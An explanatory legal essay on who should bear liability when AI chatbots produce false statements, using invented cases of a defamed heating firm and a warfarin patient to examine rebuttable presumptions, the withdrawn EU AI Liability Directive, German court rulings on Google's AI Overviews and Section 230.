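# Liability for False Statements by AI Systems: Presumptions Against Developers, Impact Assessments Before Deployment and Duties After Release

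## What the proposals ask for and what a claimant must prove today

Liability law for false statements by AI systems determines who pays when a chatbot, search assistant or similar system produces a false statement that harms someone. In most legal systems, the injured person must prove that somebody was careless, but the records that would show this usually sit with the developer, the company that builds and supplies the system. One group of proposals addresses this problem with a presumption against the developer, which the developer may disprove, a compulsory study of likely harms before release, and a duty to monitor and update the system afterwards. The European Union drafted such a presumption in 2022 and abandoned it in 2025, though related presumptions remain in its product law.

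This section uses two invented cases. In the first, a homeowner is about to sign a €12,000 contract with Tervane Heating, a fifteen-person firm that installs gas boilers, and asks a general-purpose chatbot whether the firm is reliable. The chatbot replies that a regional court fined Tervane in 2024 for forging safety certificates, and it quotes a newspaper article. Neither the fine nor the article exists. The homeowner signs with a competitor for €14,000 and some weeks later tells a Tervane employee why.

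In the other case, a man who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asks the chatbot on an online pharmacy's website whether he may take ibuprofen for a sore knee. The chatbot wrongly replies that the two are safe together at normal doses. The combination raises the risk of serious bleeding, and after a week he is in hospital with a bleeding stomach. The pharmacy rents the chatbot's model from a developer, which makes the pharmacy the deployer, the party that puts a developer's system to use.

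Both replies are false statements, meaning untrue assertions of fact in an AI system's output, whether or not anyone intended them. A hallucination is a false statement that the model produced itself and that nothing in its sources or training data supports. The Tervane reply is a hallucination. The warfarin reply may not be, since the model could have picked up the error from a bad web page.

### Why a model produces fluent falsehoods

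A language model generates text by predicting which words are likely to follow the question and the words already written. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) explains that the likely continuation tends to be true for people and events that appear often in the training data, but that for a name that appears rarely, the model relies on statistical association. For example, ChatGPT 3.5 produced a false story in which Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor who co-wrote the paper, was liable for misappropriating trade secrets. Lemley has written academic articles about trade secrets, which may explain the association. The newer GPT-4 did not repeat the accusation.

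False passages also read like true ones, down to the quotations and references, because the model has learned the form of a news report. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell add, in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, that developers tune their models on human ratings of answers, and that raters seem to find assertive answers more believable. Both papers looked at models that are now several generations old, and error rates have changed since. The findings show that specialists knew by 2023 about invented accusations against little-known people, though not that any particular developer was careless. A court can start from that knowledge when it asks what a careful developer would have tested for.

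### Four harms

The natural claim over the Tervane reply is defamation, a false statement to others that damages someone's reputation. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025) lists what a claimant must show in the United States: a false and defamatory statement of fact, its publication to a third party, fault, and damages. Tervane never used the chatbot or saw a warning on it.

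The same reply cost the homeowner €2,000, the difference between the two quotes. Here the user lost money by relying on an answer. *Mapping Generative AI rules and liability scenarios in the AI Act* (Rodríguez de Las Heras Ballell, 2025) makes the same distinction, between damage from reliance on outputs and the harm that outputs do to the people they affect. Users can prove what the system told them more easily than those people can, because they have the chat on their own screens. But they are in a weaker position when the developer points to its small print. In August 2023 ChatGPT carried a notice that it "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts", one of several such notices that Wachter and colleagues collected. A user may also have been careless, like the lawyer whom a New York court sanctioned that year for citing cases that ChatGPT had made up.

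The law gives the warfarin patient more protection because he suffered a bodily injury. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), provides compensation for such injuries, but not for reputational damage alone or the homeowner's €2,000 loss.

Wachter and colleagues use the term "careless speech" for subtle inaccuracies and oversimplifications in a confident tone, which gradually damage public knowledge. Any one of them may do no measurable harm to the person who reads it. When no claimant has a loss to prove, a rule about evidence in lawsuits does little, and any protection has to come from duties that a regulator can enforce.

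### What the claimant must prove, and where the evidence is

Most claims outside product law depend on fault, which means intent or a failure to take the care the law requires. According to the Future of Life Institute (2023), a non-profit that works on AI governance, the claimant must usually prove damage, fault by the person sued, and that the fault caused the damage.

To prove fault, Tervane must show what a careful developer would have done and that this one did not do it. Bloomberg Government suggests that courts may ask whether the company built, trained or released its model with reckless disregard for the falsehoods it would probably produce, and whether it failed to correct reported errors. The evidence is in test results, filter settings and complaint records. Henderson and colleagues describe "red teaming", in which testers deliberately try to provoke harmful output, as a regular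 practice, so there is a fair chance that the developer has a file on false accusations, but Tervane cannot read it. The warfarin patient faces two companies, each with its own files, and does not know whose decision led to the answer he got.

Damage is easier to prove when the claimant holds the records, such as hospital bills or cancelled orders. Tervane, however, knows of one lost customer, and only because he happened to mention it. Finding out how many other people got the same reply requires the developer's logs. Asking the chatbot again proves little, because the model may generate a different answer each time and the developer may have replaced it since.

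Causation has two links, from the developer's fault to the output and from the output to the harm. The European Commission's draft *AI Liability Directive* (2022) identifies the first as the hard one, because it may be excessively difficult to prove that a specific input for which someone is responsible caused the specific output that did the damage. Suppose the patient proves that the developer never tested its model on drug interactions. The developer can reply that testing reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them, and that this one might have occurred anyway. To refute that, an expert would need the model as it was on the day. Such expert work costs money before anyone knows whether the claim is good, and the Commission thought the expense might deter some victims from suing. The second link can be proved with more ordinary testimony, such as evidence of whether the patient would have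 taken ibuprofen whatever he read.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that existing defamation law already reaches the creator of a language model where a defective design led to the publication of the defamatory content. That may well be right about which claims the law recognises, but Tervane would still have to prove the defective design without the files. Bloomberg Government reports that most of the American suits so far have ended in dismissal or a quiet settlement, often before any substantive ruling. This is consistent with proof being the obstacle, but it could also be because many of the claims were weak.

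### Burden of proof and rebuttable presumption

The burden of proof determines which side loses if a fact remains unproved. In a fault-based claim, that side is normally the claimant. Under a rebuttable presumption, once the claimant has proved certain facts, the court treats a further fact as true unless the other side disproves it. If a statute presumed fault whenever a developer could not produce a pre-release safety study, Tervane could establish fault by showing the false reply and the missing study.

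A full reversal of the burden of proof goes further than a rebuttable presumption, because the defendant must disprove the point at issue from the outset, even if the claimant has shown nothing that suggests fault. The European Commission deliberately chose rebuttable presumptions instead, calling them "the least interventionist tool". Businesses had warned against a full reversal in its consultation.

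To defeat a presumption, a developer may have to produce some evidence or, which is much harder, persuade the court. Lawyers call both duties the "burden of proof". Suppose the law presumes that the developer in the Tervane case was at fault. If the developer only has to produce some evidence, it files a test report and the presumption drops away. The court then weighs all the evidence, and if it is undecided, Tervane loses, just as it would have without the presumption. If the developer has to persuade the court that it took proper care, filing the report is not enough by itself, and an undecided court finds for Tervane on that point. The weaker version may help Tervane little against a large company, which can nearly always file something, though Tervane would at least see a document it could not otherwise get.

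A drafter also has to choose whether to presume falsity, fault, causation or defect. If the law presumes one, the claimant must still prove the others.

| The law presumes | The court takes it as true that | The claimant must still show |
|---|---|---|
| Falsity | no court fined Tervane | fault, its link to the reply, and the lost business |
| Fault | the developer took too little care over replies about firms | that the reply was false, that the lack of care led to it, and the lost business |
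| Causation (from fault to output) | the developer's lack of care led to the reply | the lack of care itself, that the reply was false, and the lost business |
| Defect | the pharmacy's chatbot lacks the safety that patients may expect | the injury, and that the defect caused it |

Falsity is often the easiest of these for a claimant to prove. Tervane can ask the court for an extract from its register, but it would have more trouble disproving a vaguer accusation, such as that its customers distrust it. Defect is an element of strict liability, which does not depend on fault. A developer whose test records show no failings may still have supplied a defective product, so evidence that rebuts a presumption of fault does not necessarily rebut a presumption of defect.

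### How the three instruments should work together

An impact assessment is a written study, done before deployment, of whom a system may harm, how likely that harm is and what the developer will do about it. For a general-purpose chatbot, it would have to cover people and firms that never use the product. An assessor might ask the model about a thousand small companies, count the invented accusations, and record which changes to the system reduced that number. Without a duty to do this, a court may have no such record to examine.

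The presumption gives the developer a reason to make that record and hand it over, as the Commission's draft shows. The AI Act, the EU's general regulation on AI, makes developers keep documentation on the systems it classes as high-risk, but gives injured people no right to see it. The draft would have let courts order disclosure, and if a defendant disobeyed, the court would have presumed a breach of the duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove. The three instruments therefore also need a power to order disclosure, because otherwise a claimant cannot tell a missing assessment from one the developer has kept secret. The link to high-risk systems is a weakness for false statements in particular. As Rodríguez de Las Heras Ballell points out, the AI Act covers general-purpose models under a separate scheme, and the chatbot that maligned Tervane runs on such a model.

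Assessments also give developers a reason not to be candid. If a developer records twelve invented accusations in a thousand test questions, Tervane can use that record against it in court. Unless there is a penalty for leaving the test out, the developer is better off doing so. The presumption therefore has to treat a missing or empty assessment more harshly than an unflattering one. This is hard to draft, because a judge must then distinguish a thin study from a thorough one.

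An assessment describes the system as it was before release. Afterwards, developers change their models, users put them to untested uses, and the facts change. For example, a drug warning issued in March can make false an answer that was true in February. Post-market monitoring, the systematic collection and review of evidence about how a system behaves after release, extends the developer's duty of care to cover these changes. Once Tervane complains, the developer knows about the error, and Bloomberg Government expects courts to treat a failure to act after notice as evidence of reckless disregard. Similarly, the EU's Product Liability Directive already prevents a manufacturer from escaping liability by showing that a defect arose after sale if the cause was a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control.

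### Where the EU texts stand

The Commission proposed the draft AI Liability Directive on 28 September 2022 and formally withdrew it in October 2025, according to *AI liability directive*, the European Parliament's page tracking the file. The Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, including software, that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The AI Act has been in force since 1 August 2024. According to Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) delayed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products.

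The argument has continued since the withdrawal. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a European Parliament debate in October 2026 in which Socialist and Green members called for a new liability act. Arba Kokalari, the centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the AI Act amendments, answered that the AI Act is already a full rulebook. Since 2 August, the EU's AI Office has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models, which Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute called a key milestone in an October interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). But fines do not compensate the people harmed, and the AI Act has no liability rules. The warfarin patient may have a claim under the Product Liability Directive if the pharmacy's chatbot reached the market after 8 December. Tervane must prove its case under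 national law, because the Directive compensates only natural persons.

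## Deciding whose statement it is

Before Tervane Heating can benefit from a presumption, a court has to accept that the developer is responsible for the chatbot's reply. If the reply legally counts as someone else's statement, the court may never consider whether the developer took enough care.

The law could classify the reply about the forged certificates in four ways. It could be the developer's own statement, as if an employee had written it. It could be a third party's content that the developer merely passes on, as a search engine does when it lists web pages. Such intermediaries are usually liable for illegal content only after someone has told them about it. It could be the user's statement, as a libellous letter is the statement of the person who typed it, not of the word processor's maker. Or it could be nobody's statement, only the result of a faulty service, because a program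 doesn't mean anything by its output.

The accusation against Tervane is best treated as the developer's own statement, because the model invented it. No newspaper or web page had carried it, so the model was not passing it on, and the homeowner had asked only whether the firm was reliable. The view that the reply has no speaker has some philosophical appeal, but it would end a defamation claim, which needs somebody who published the statement. Tervane would then have to argue that the product was defective, and lawyers disagree over whether information is a product. The warfarin reply is less clear-cut, because the model may have repeated an error from a real web page.

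### The Munich judgment

A regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), had to choose between these descriptions on 28 May 2026, in case 26 O 869/26. A publishing company and its subsidiary had asked for an injunction against Google over AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above ordinary search results. The parent company owns twelve publishing brands and runs an online shop called Verlagshaus24. The subsidiary publishes books and magazines on technology and history.

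On 20 January 2026, a search for the shop's name and "Betrugsmasche", German for a scam, produced an overview that began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. Google's autocomplete had suggested the word "Betrugsmasche". A search on 26 January produced a similar overview. Between them, the overviews alleged that the publishers lured customers into subscriptions without their knowledge, demanded money that customers had already paid, kept changing names to avoid identification and ignored letters. Both cited a law firm's warning, but it was about other companies and did not mention the publishers.

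The publishers' lawyers complained by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and pointed them to an online form, which they used. On 10 February a search still returned much the same text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Later overviews were different and warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm.

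Google argued that it only displayed other people's information automatically, and so owed nothing until somebody notified it of an obvious violation. German law calls a person in that position an indirect interferer. The court instead classed Google as a direct interferer, somebody whose own conduct causes the harm. Google had introduced the AI and offered it to users, and only Google could influence its algorithms, so it had to answer for the results. The court gave three reasons for treating the overviews as Google's own content:

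- **Wording and structure.** The overviews affirmed the query, sorted the allegations under headings such as "Typical scams" and ended with advice on what to do. None of the linked pages presented the material in that way.
- **Invented content.** None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the dubious firms or alleged the name changes. The court gave this point the most weight.
- **A gap in protection.** The publishers could not sue the owners of the linked pages, who had never made the accusations. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, the victim of a falsehood that takes some work to disprove would have no effective remedy.

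The point about wording applies most broadly and is probably the easiest to attack on appeal, because it would make Google the author of even a perfectly faithful summary. The other two points depend on the accusation having no source. They fit Tervane even better than the publishers, since the article that the chatbot quoted does not exist.

At the hearing, Google argued that users know not to trust AI output blindly and can check it against the links. The court said this might be true, but held that a speaker normally remains liable for a statement even if further research would disprove it. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper front pages and website teasers, because many people read no further. The overviews made complete statements and contained no hint that they might be unreliable. The court added that the feature would lose much of its value if users had to open all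 the links anyway. A prominent warning would supply the missing hint, but the rule about further research would still apply.

German law requires the speaker to show that a claim is true if it seriously damages a reputation, much like the presumption of falsity described earlier. For several of the factual claims, the publishers therefore did not have to show falsity. Google offered customer reviews by unknown people as evidence, which the court found insufficient. The publishers had the burden of proof on a milder claim, that they worked with a debt collector, and lost on it. They also lost on an allegation of unethical selling and debt collection, because it appeared in neither overview.

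The order forbids Google to make or spread the remaining claims. Each violation can bring a fine of up to €250,000 or up to six months' detention for its managers. The court refused to limit the order to Germany. Google pointed out that the texts no longer appeared, but it had not signed an undertaking with a penalty attached, and the court thought the algorithms might produce the claims again. Google must pay 80% of the court costs, and each publisher 10%.

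An injunction of this kind does not require fault, so the publishers never had to show that Google had tested its system badly. A claim for damages would normally require proof of fault. A ruling like this one would therefore help Tervane to stop the accusation, but not to recover its lost profit on the €12,000 contract. A presumption of fault would still be useful for recovering that loss.

The ruling was not final when Connor (2026) reported on 12 June, in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, that Google would appeal. No appeal decision appears to have followed by early December 2026. Because these are interim proceedings, the case can go no higher than Munich's higher regional court. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, may still consider the issue through a different case. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno) reports that in May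 2026 a court in Hamm based a parallel duty on unfair-competition law and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court.

### What changed since the autocomplete ruling

The Federal Court of Justice had dealt with a related problem on 14 May 2013, in case VI ZR 269/12. When people typed a businessman's name into Google, autocomplete added "Scientology" and "fraud". As LG München I summarises the ruling, Google's own program formed the word combinations, so Google was in principle responsible for them. But the Federal Court treated the wrong as a failure to prevent harm, and a duty to prevent harm covers only what is possible and reasonable. For autocomplete, that duty generally began when Google learned of a possible violation.

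In 2018 the Federal Court gave ordinary search results stronger protection. It reasoned that nobody could use the internet sensibly without search engines, and that an operator has no contact with the people who wrote the pages it lists. The Munich court found neither reason convincing for AI Overviews, because links alone make the internet usable and Google can compare an overview with the underlying pages without contacting anybody.

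| | Autocomplete (2013) | Search results (2018) | AI Overviews (Munich, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What users see | suggested search words | links and short extracts | a complete answer |
| Whose content it is | the operator's, in principle | third parties' | the operator's |
| When the duty to check begins | on notice | on notice | left open, because Google had notice |
| Which violations count | obvious ones, as the Munich court reads the ruling | obvious ones | any violation |

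The 2013 ruling had thus already accepted that Google is responsible for words its program puts together. Because the Munich court called the overviews Google's own statements, it could have dropped the need for notice altogether. Instead, it said that one might consider requiring a check only after a complaint, and did not decide the question because the publishers had complained through two channels. It clearly rejected, however, the limit to obvious violations. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's commentary, suggests that this rejection may matter more to search companies than the question of authorship. Under this approach, once Tervane complained, the developer could not refuse to investigate on the ground that the falsehood wasn't obvious. Whether the developer would also be responsible for customers Tervane lost before complaining remains open.

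A chatbot that answers without searching the web has no linked pages to compare its reply with. This does not necessarily protect its developer, because the lack of any source for a serious accusation is a reason to withdraw it. Vetrugno reports that in September 2025 a Hamburg court applied personality rights to a chatbot's fabrication. According to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026), a Frankfurt court accepted in principle that month that a company could be liable for a false AI Overview, but dismissed the case because the summary was not false.

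A Berlin court took a different view of Google's overviews four days after the Munich judgment. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume company objected to AI answers that named sellers of cheap imitations of its scents. The court rejected the company's trademark and competition claims. It reasoned that users recognise the overview as a new format for search results and do not expect Google to create its own content. It also found that Google had no decisive influence over the answer, which depended on what third parties had published.

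SKW Schwarz, another law firm, considers the two judgments compatible in *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), while Grünecker sees markedly different views and prefers Berlin's. The outcomes are easy to reconcile, because trademark liability depends on whether Google used the brand names in its own commercial communication, which has little to do with defamation. SKW Schwarz also notes that the Berlin texts largely stayed within what the search results contained. The reasoning is harder to reconcile, because the Munich court stressed that Google controls the algorithms, while the Berlin court stressed that Google does not steer what they produce about a particular product. Both descriptions are accurate for a language model. Control over the algorithms seems the better ground for liability, because a developer with that control can reduce the number of false statements even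 if it cannot foresee any particular one.

Grünecker objects that treating every generated response as the provider's own could greatly expand liability and encourage overly restrictive moderation. This is a serious worry for accurate summaries of other people's pages, but less so for invented accusations, because the public loses nothing if the developer suppresses them. A drafter could therefore treat a reply as the developer's own unless the developer shows that the reply faithfully reproduced a source. The developer should have to show this because it has the records of which pages the system retrieved.

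### Section 230 and generated text

In the United States, deciding whose statement it is involves Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal statute. It provides that nobody may treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information from another "information content provider", which it defines as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. Defamation is a matter of state law, and Section 230 overrides state law that is inconsistent with it. If this immunity covers generated text, Tervane would lose even if a state legislature presumed fault, causation and falsity.

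The argument against immunity starts from that definition. When a model composes a sentence that nobody else has written, its developer seems to have had at least some part in creating it. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held in *Roommates.com* (2008) that a website loses protection when it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. In the Tervane reply, the unlawful part is the invented fine, and only the developer's system contributed it. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at the 2023 Supreme Court hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google* that AI-generated content goes beyond selecting or digesting what others wrote and so falls outside the protection, but the Court decided the case without interpreting Section 230.

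Those who favour immunity reply that a model works from other people's text and responds to the user's prompt, while the developer chooses none of the words. American courts have also protected automated editing that produced harmful results. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a Google search extract ran a man's name together with the description of a child-indecency case that happened to be listed next to his own. The federal appeals court in Cincinnati held that Section 230 protected Google. An AI summary of a web page can look like a longer version of such an extract. Those who favour immunity also argue that developers who could be sued over any sentence would withhold many useful answers.

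The *O'Kroley* argument works well for systems that quote or condense. It does not extend to the Tervane reply, because both fragments of the extract in *O'Kroley* came from a page that somebody else had published. In 2023, Henderson and colleagues similarly found that immunity depends on the technical details of the system, and argued that AI should not be categorically immune. A drawback of this approach is that a developer might be safer if its pharmacy chatbot copied a bad web page about warfarin than if the chatbot worked out its own answer, even if the second method made fewer mistakes.

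Few courts have ruled on this point. OpenAI won *Walters v. OpenAI*, a well-known defamation suit over a chatbot's reply, in 2025 on grounds of defamation law. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, reports that a Ninth Circuit panel refused to let Meta immediately appeal a lower court's denial of Section 230 immunity. The case, *California v. Meta*, did not concern generated text. If the same rule applies to suits over chatbot replies, a developer that loses the immunity argument early on will generally have to defend the rest of the case before it can appeal, and an appeal ruling on the question will take longer.

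### Who in the chain should carry the presumption

The Munich court did not need to divide responsibility, because Google offered the AI to users and was also the only one able to influence its algorithms. Vetrugno concludes that any company that places a generative system between itself and the public now owns the output. This goes further than the judgment, which relied on both facts about Google together. In the warfarin case, the pharmacy offers the chatbot while the developer controls the model.

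The patient read the answer on the pharmacy's website and may never learn whose model produced it. The pharmacy should therefore answer for the statement as its own, so that he does not have to work out the supply contract before he knows whom to sue. But a presumption of fault against the pharmacy alone would fall on a company that never saw the model's test results. It makes more sense to apply the presumption to each company for the decisions it made and has records of. The developer would have to show how it tested the model and which errors about medicines it knew of. The pharmacy would have to show what documents and instructions it gave the chatbot, whether it tried common drug questions before launch, and how it handled complaints.

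Each company will probably blame the other. If the developer proves that its model normally warns about warfarin and ibuprofen, and that the warning disappeared because the pharmacy had told the chatbot to keep answers short and reassuring, that would do much to rebut the presumption against the developer. If nobody can establish which company's decision caused the answer, both presumptions should stand, because the patient, unlike the companies, had no say in how the system was set up. The companies can then divide the liability between themselves.

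This arrangement is hard on small deployers. A pharmacy has little power to make a large developer hand over test files, and without them it may be unable to defend itself. A statute could give the deployer the same right to the developer's records that the claimant has. It could also let the pharmacy recover from the developer whatever it paid because of the developer's mistakes.

If the homeowner copies the Tervane reply into a neighbourhood chat group, he makes a statement of his own, which ordinary defamation law can deal with. A presumption against him would serve little purpose, since Tervane can read the post and he has no hidden test files. His carelessness should not clear the developer, because people predictably share what they read. The case is different if he supplied the falsehood himself, for example by asking for a mock news report about a crooked boiler firm called Tervane.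 A leading question is not enough, since the Munich query contained the word for a scam and the court still attributed the answer to Google.

American law might protect the homeowner. Section 230 covers users as well as services, and in *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006) the California Supreme Court applied it to a woman who had reposted someone else's text. If the chatbot's reply counts as the developer's information, the developer is exposed to liability, but the homeowner has shared information from another content provider and would be protected. The pharmacy could try the same defence for the model it rents, though its own instructions and documents might make it partly responsible for the answer.

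### Models that anyone can download and modify

The hardest case is a model that anyone can download. Suppose a software firm takes such a model, trains it further on posts from a home-repair forum and sells it to a website that compares tradespeople. The model then produces the accusation against Tervane on that website. The original developer has no log of the conversation and cannot correct the website's copy. The software firm knows little about how the developer trained the original.

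The presumption should start with the software firm, because it supplied the version that produced the statement. Similarly, under EU product law, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it also counts as a manufacturer. It is hard to decide which changes are substantial. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines for the AI Act treat a company that modifies a general-purpose model as its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. This is a poor test for false statements, because a small amount of further training can make a model much more likely to answer questions about firms it has no information on.

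A better method is to compare how the two versions behave, which is possible while the original can still be downloaded. An expert could ask both the same thousand questions about small firms. If the original invents 12 accusations and the modified version 60, the modification accounts for roughly 48 of the 60 (80%), and chance is not a plausible explanation. The original developer then has good grounds for rebutting any presumption against it. If the figures are 12 and 18, the difference could easily be chance, and both companies should stay in the case. The comparison cannot prove what caused the one reply about Tervane, but a difference in error rates may be the best evidence available.

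The original developer should still have to account for its work before release, including whether it tested for invented accusations and told downloaders what it found. It should not face a presumption for failing to correct copies it cannot reach. Some claimants will then find nobody who can pay them, when the software firm is bankrupt or impossible to trace, and they could reasonably object that the developer chose to release something it could never recall. But a developer that answered for every later version would face costs it could not limit, and would probably stop releasing models this way. Confining its responsibility to the period before release therefore seems the better compromise.

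## Drafting a presumption of fault or causation

After deciding which company answers for a false statement, a drafter has to choose what the court will presume against it. The draft AI Liability Directive, which the Commission withdrew in 2025, is still the most useful text to work from. Its main presumption concerned the causal link between the defendant's fault and the AI system's output. The claimant would normally have to prove fault, and the court would presume it only if the defendant disobeyed an order to hand over evidence. A general presumption of fault would go considerably further than the Commission's draft.

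### Article 3: disclosure and a presumed breach

The draft applied to claims for damages that depend on fault and do not arise from a contract. Firms as well as individuals could have brought such claims, so Tervane would have qualified. National law would still have determined what counts as fault, which losses a claimant could recover and the standard of proof.

Article 3 dealt with evidence, but only evidence about high-risk systems. The AI Act puts software that evaluates job applicants in this class. Suppose such a system falsely reports that an applicant's last employer dismissed her for theft, and she does not get the job. Under the text in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)496*, she would proceed as follows:

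1. She asks the developer, or the company that used the system, for relevant evidence such as accuracy tests.
2. If they refuse, she asks a court to order disclosure and offers enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. She can do this before she sues.
3. The court orders whatever disclosure is necessary and proportionate, with protection for trade secrets. It can also order a company to preserve evidence.
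4. If she has sued and the defendant disobeys the order, the court presumes that the defendant breached the duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove. The defendant may rebut this.

A refusal at the first step has no such consequence, as the European Commission explained in the draft's recitals, the paragraphs of reasons that precede the articles. If she sues only the company that rejected her, the court can order the developer to produce its files once she has tried every proportionate way of getting the evidence from the defendant. But if the developer ignores the order, the court presumes nothing, because she has not sued the developer, so she would do better to sue both companies.

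Article 3 also covered only evidence the defendant had "at its disposal". A developer that never tested for false accusations has no test results to withhold, so it can comply with a disclosure order and avoid the presumption. This matters less for high-risk systems, because the AI Act requires their developers to keep records, and a missing record may be a breach. For other systems, a developer that withheld test results would face the presumption, but one that never ran the tests would not.

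The European Commission limited disclosure to high-risk systems because only their developers had to keep the relevant records, and it thought requiring the same documentation from other developers would be disproportionate. But a duty to hand over existing records costs much less than a duty to create them. The Commission's argument has also weakened since 2022, because the final AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they tested them. Those duties have applied since August 2025. Yet when the Commission updated the draft in July 2024 to match the final Act, it left disclosure limited to high-risk systems.

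### Article 4: a presumed causal link

Under Article 4, the court would presume that the defendant's fault led to the output if three conditions held:

- The claimant had proved the defendant's fault, or the court had presumed it under Article 3. The fault had to be a breach of a duty "directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred".
- It was reasonably likely, in the circumstances, that the fault had influenced the output.
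- The claimant had proved that the output caused the damage.

The first two conditions exclude breaches that have little to do with the harm. The Commission's example was a developer that fails to file a required document with an authority, which doesn't change what the system produces. By contrast, if a company uses a system outside the limits that its duty of care sets, and the damage occurs during that use, the breach probably influenced the output.

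The second condition could affect whether a claimant proves causation, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a chatbot invents accusations in 12 out of 1,000 test questions about small firms, and its developer carelessly left out a filter that would have reduced this to 3. If the filter adds no new errors, the chance that it would have prevented any given false accusation is (12 − 3) / 12, or 75%. An English court would accept that the omission caused the reply, because it asks only whether this is more likely than not. A German court might not, because German judges normally need to be practically certain. With the presumption, the claimant should succeed on causation in both countries, unless the developer rebuts it.

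If the filter would only have reduced the number to 9, the chance is 25%. Without a presumption, the claimant would then fail in both countries. Whether 25% is "reasonably likely" is unclear, because the draft did not define the phrase. If it is, the developer may have to pay in full for an error that would probably have occurred anyway. Under the recitals, the developer could rebut the presumption by showing that its fault could not have caused the damage, but a 25% chance that it did makes this impossible. A new statute should specify the required likelihood. It could reasonably require that the missing precaution would have prevented a substantial share of similar errors.

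To use the presumption against the developer of a high-risk system, the claimant had to show that the developer had breached the AI Act's requirements on training data, transparency, human oversight, or accuracy and security, or had failed to take corrective action immediately. A deployer was at fault if it ignored the instructions for use or gave the system unsuitable input data. The presumption did not apply if the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably obtain enough evidence and expertise to prove the causal link. The Commission hoped that this exception would encourage companies to document their systems and disclose the results.

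For other systems, including most chatbots, the presumption applied only if the court found that proving the link would be excessively difficult for the claimant. The claimant would not have had to explain how the system worked or why this made proof hard. Courts would probably have accepted the difficulty almost routinely for language models, since even the developer can rarely trace one sentence to one training decision. The presumption applied to private users only if they had materially interfered with how the system operated, or had failed to set its operating conditions when they were required and able to do so.

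### Tervane's claim under the draft

Recital 15 would have been an obstacle for Tervane before either article applied. In it, the Commission wrote that there was no need to cover damage caused by "a human assessment followed by a human act or omission" when the AI system had only provided information or advice. The homeowner read the reply about forged certificates, considered it and hired a competitor. The warfarin patient also acted on what he had read. Taken literally, the recital excludes most of the financial and physical harm that false statements cause.

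The Commission's reason was that causation in such cases is no harder to prove than in cases without AI. This is true of the link between the reply and the lost contract, but Article 4 addressed the link between the developer's carelessness and the reply, which AI does make harder to prove. Tervane could also argue that a recital does not bind a court, and that its reputation suffered as soon as the homeowner believed the reply. A new statute should avoid the dispute by stating that it covers both harm to people who rely on a false statement and harm that their reliance causes to others.

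If Tervane overcame this objection, it still could not use Article 3 to obtain the developer's test files, because a general-purpose chatbot is not a high-risk system. It would then have to prove fault in the ordinary way. The AI Act's documentation duties for general-purpose models would not help, because they mainly serve regulators and companies that build on the models, rather than protecting the reputation of firms like Tervane. National law could supply a suitable duty of care, but Tervane would have to show a breach without the files. The claim would therefore stall before Tervane could use the presumption of causation, although it could probably satisfy the draft's other conditions.

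The result is different if Tervane already knew about the accusation. Suppose it sent the developer an extract from the court register on 1 March, and the homeowner received the same false reply on 20 March. Tervane could try to prove fault from its own correspondence, by arguing that a careful developer would have blocked the accusation within 19 days. If the court agreed, it would probably presume that the delay led to the reply, and the homeowner's evidence could then show that the reply lost Tervane a customer. The draft would have given some help to firms that had already found and reported a falsehood, but little for the customers they lost before then.

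The warfarin patient might have had a stronger claim, because the draft covered a system's failure to produce an output as well as its actual outputs. He could have relied on the chatbot's failure to warn him about bleeding. If medical-device law made the pharmacy's chatbot a high-risk system, he could also have asked for the developer's files.

### Earlier proposals that presumed more

The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, which the Commission set up in 2018, had recommended stronger rules in its November 2019 report. It proposed that if a company failed to log what its technology did, or denied the victim reasonable access to the logs, the court should presume whatever the missing information would have proved. The group also proposed reversing the burden of proving fault where the victim would find it disproportionately difficult or expensive to establish the standard of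 care and prove a breach.

On 20 October 2020, the European Parliament adopted a resolution by Axel Voss, a German centre-right member. According to Parliament's page on the file, the resolution called for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems. For other systems, it kept liability based on fault but required the operator to prove that it had taken due care, for example by monitoring the system and installing updates. Under that rule, Tervane would not have needed to see the test files to establish fault.

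| Proposal | What the claimant shows first | What the court presumes |
|---|---|---|
| Expert group, 2019 | missing logs, or no reasonable access to them | the fact that the logs would have proved |
| Parliament, 2020, for systems that are not high-risk | harm caused by the system | the operator's fault |
| Draft Directive, Article 3 | a defendant disobeyed an order to disclose evidence about a high-risk system | breach of the duty that the evidence was meant to prove |
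| Draft Directive, Article 4 | fault, its likely influence on the output, and harm from the output | the link between the fault and the output |

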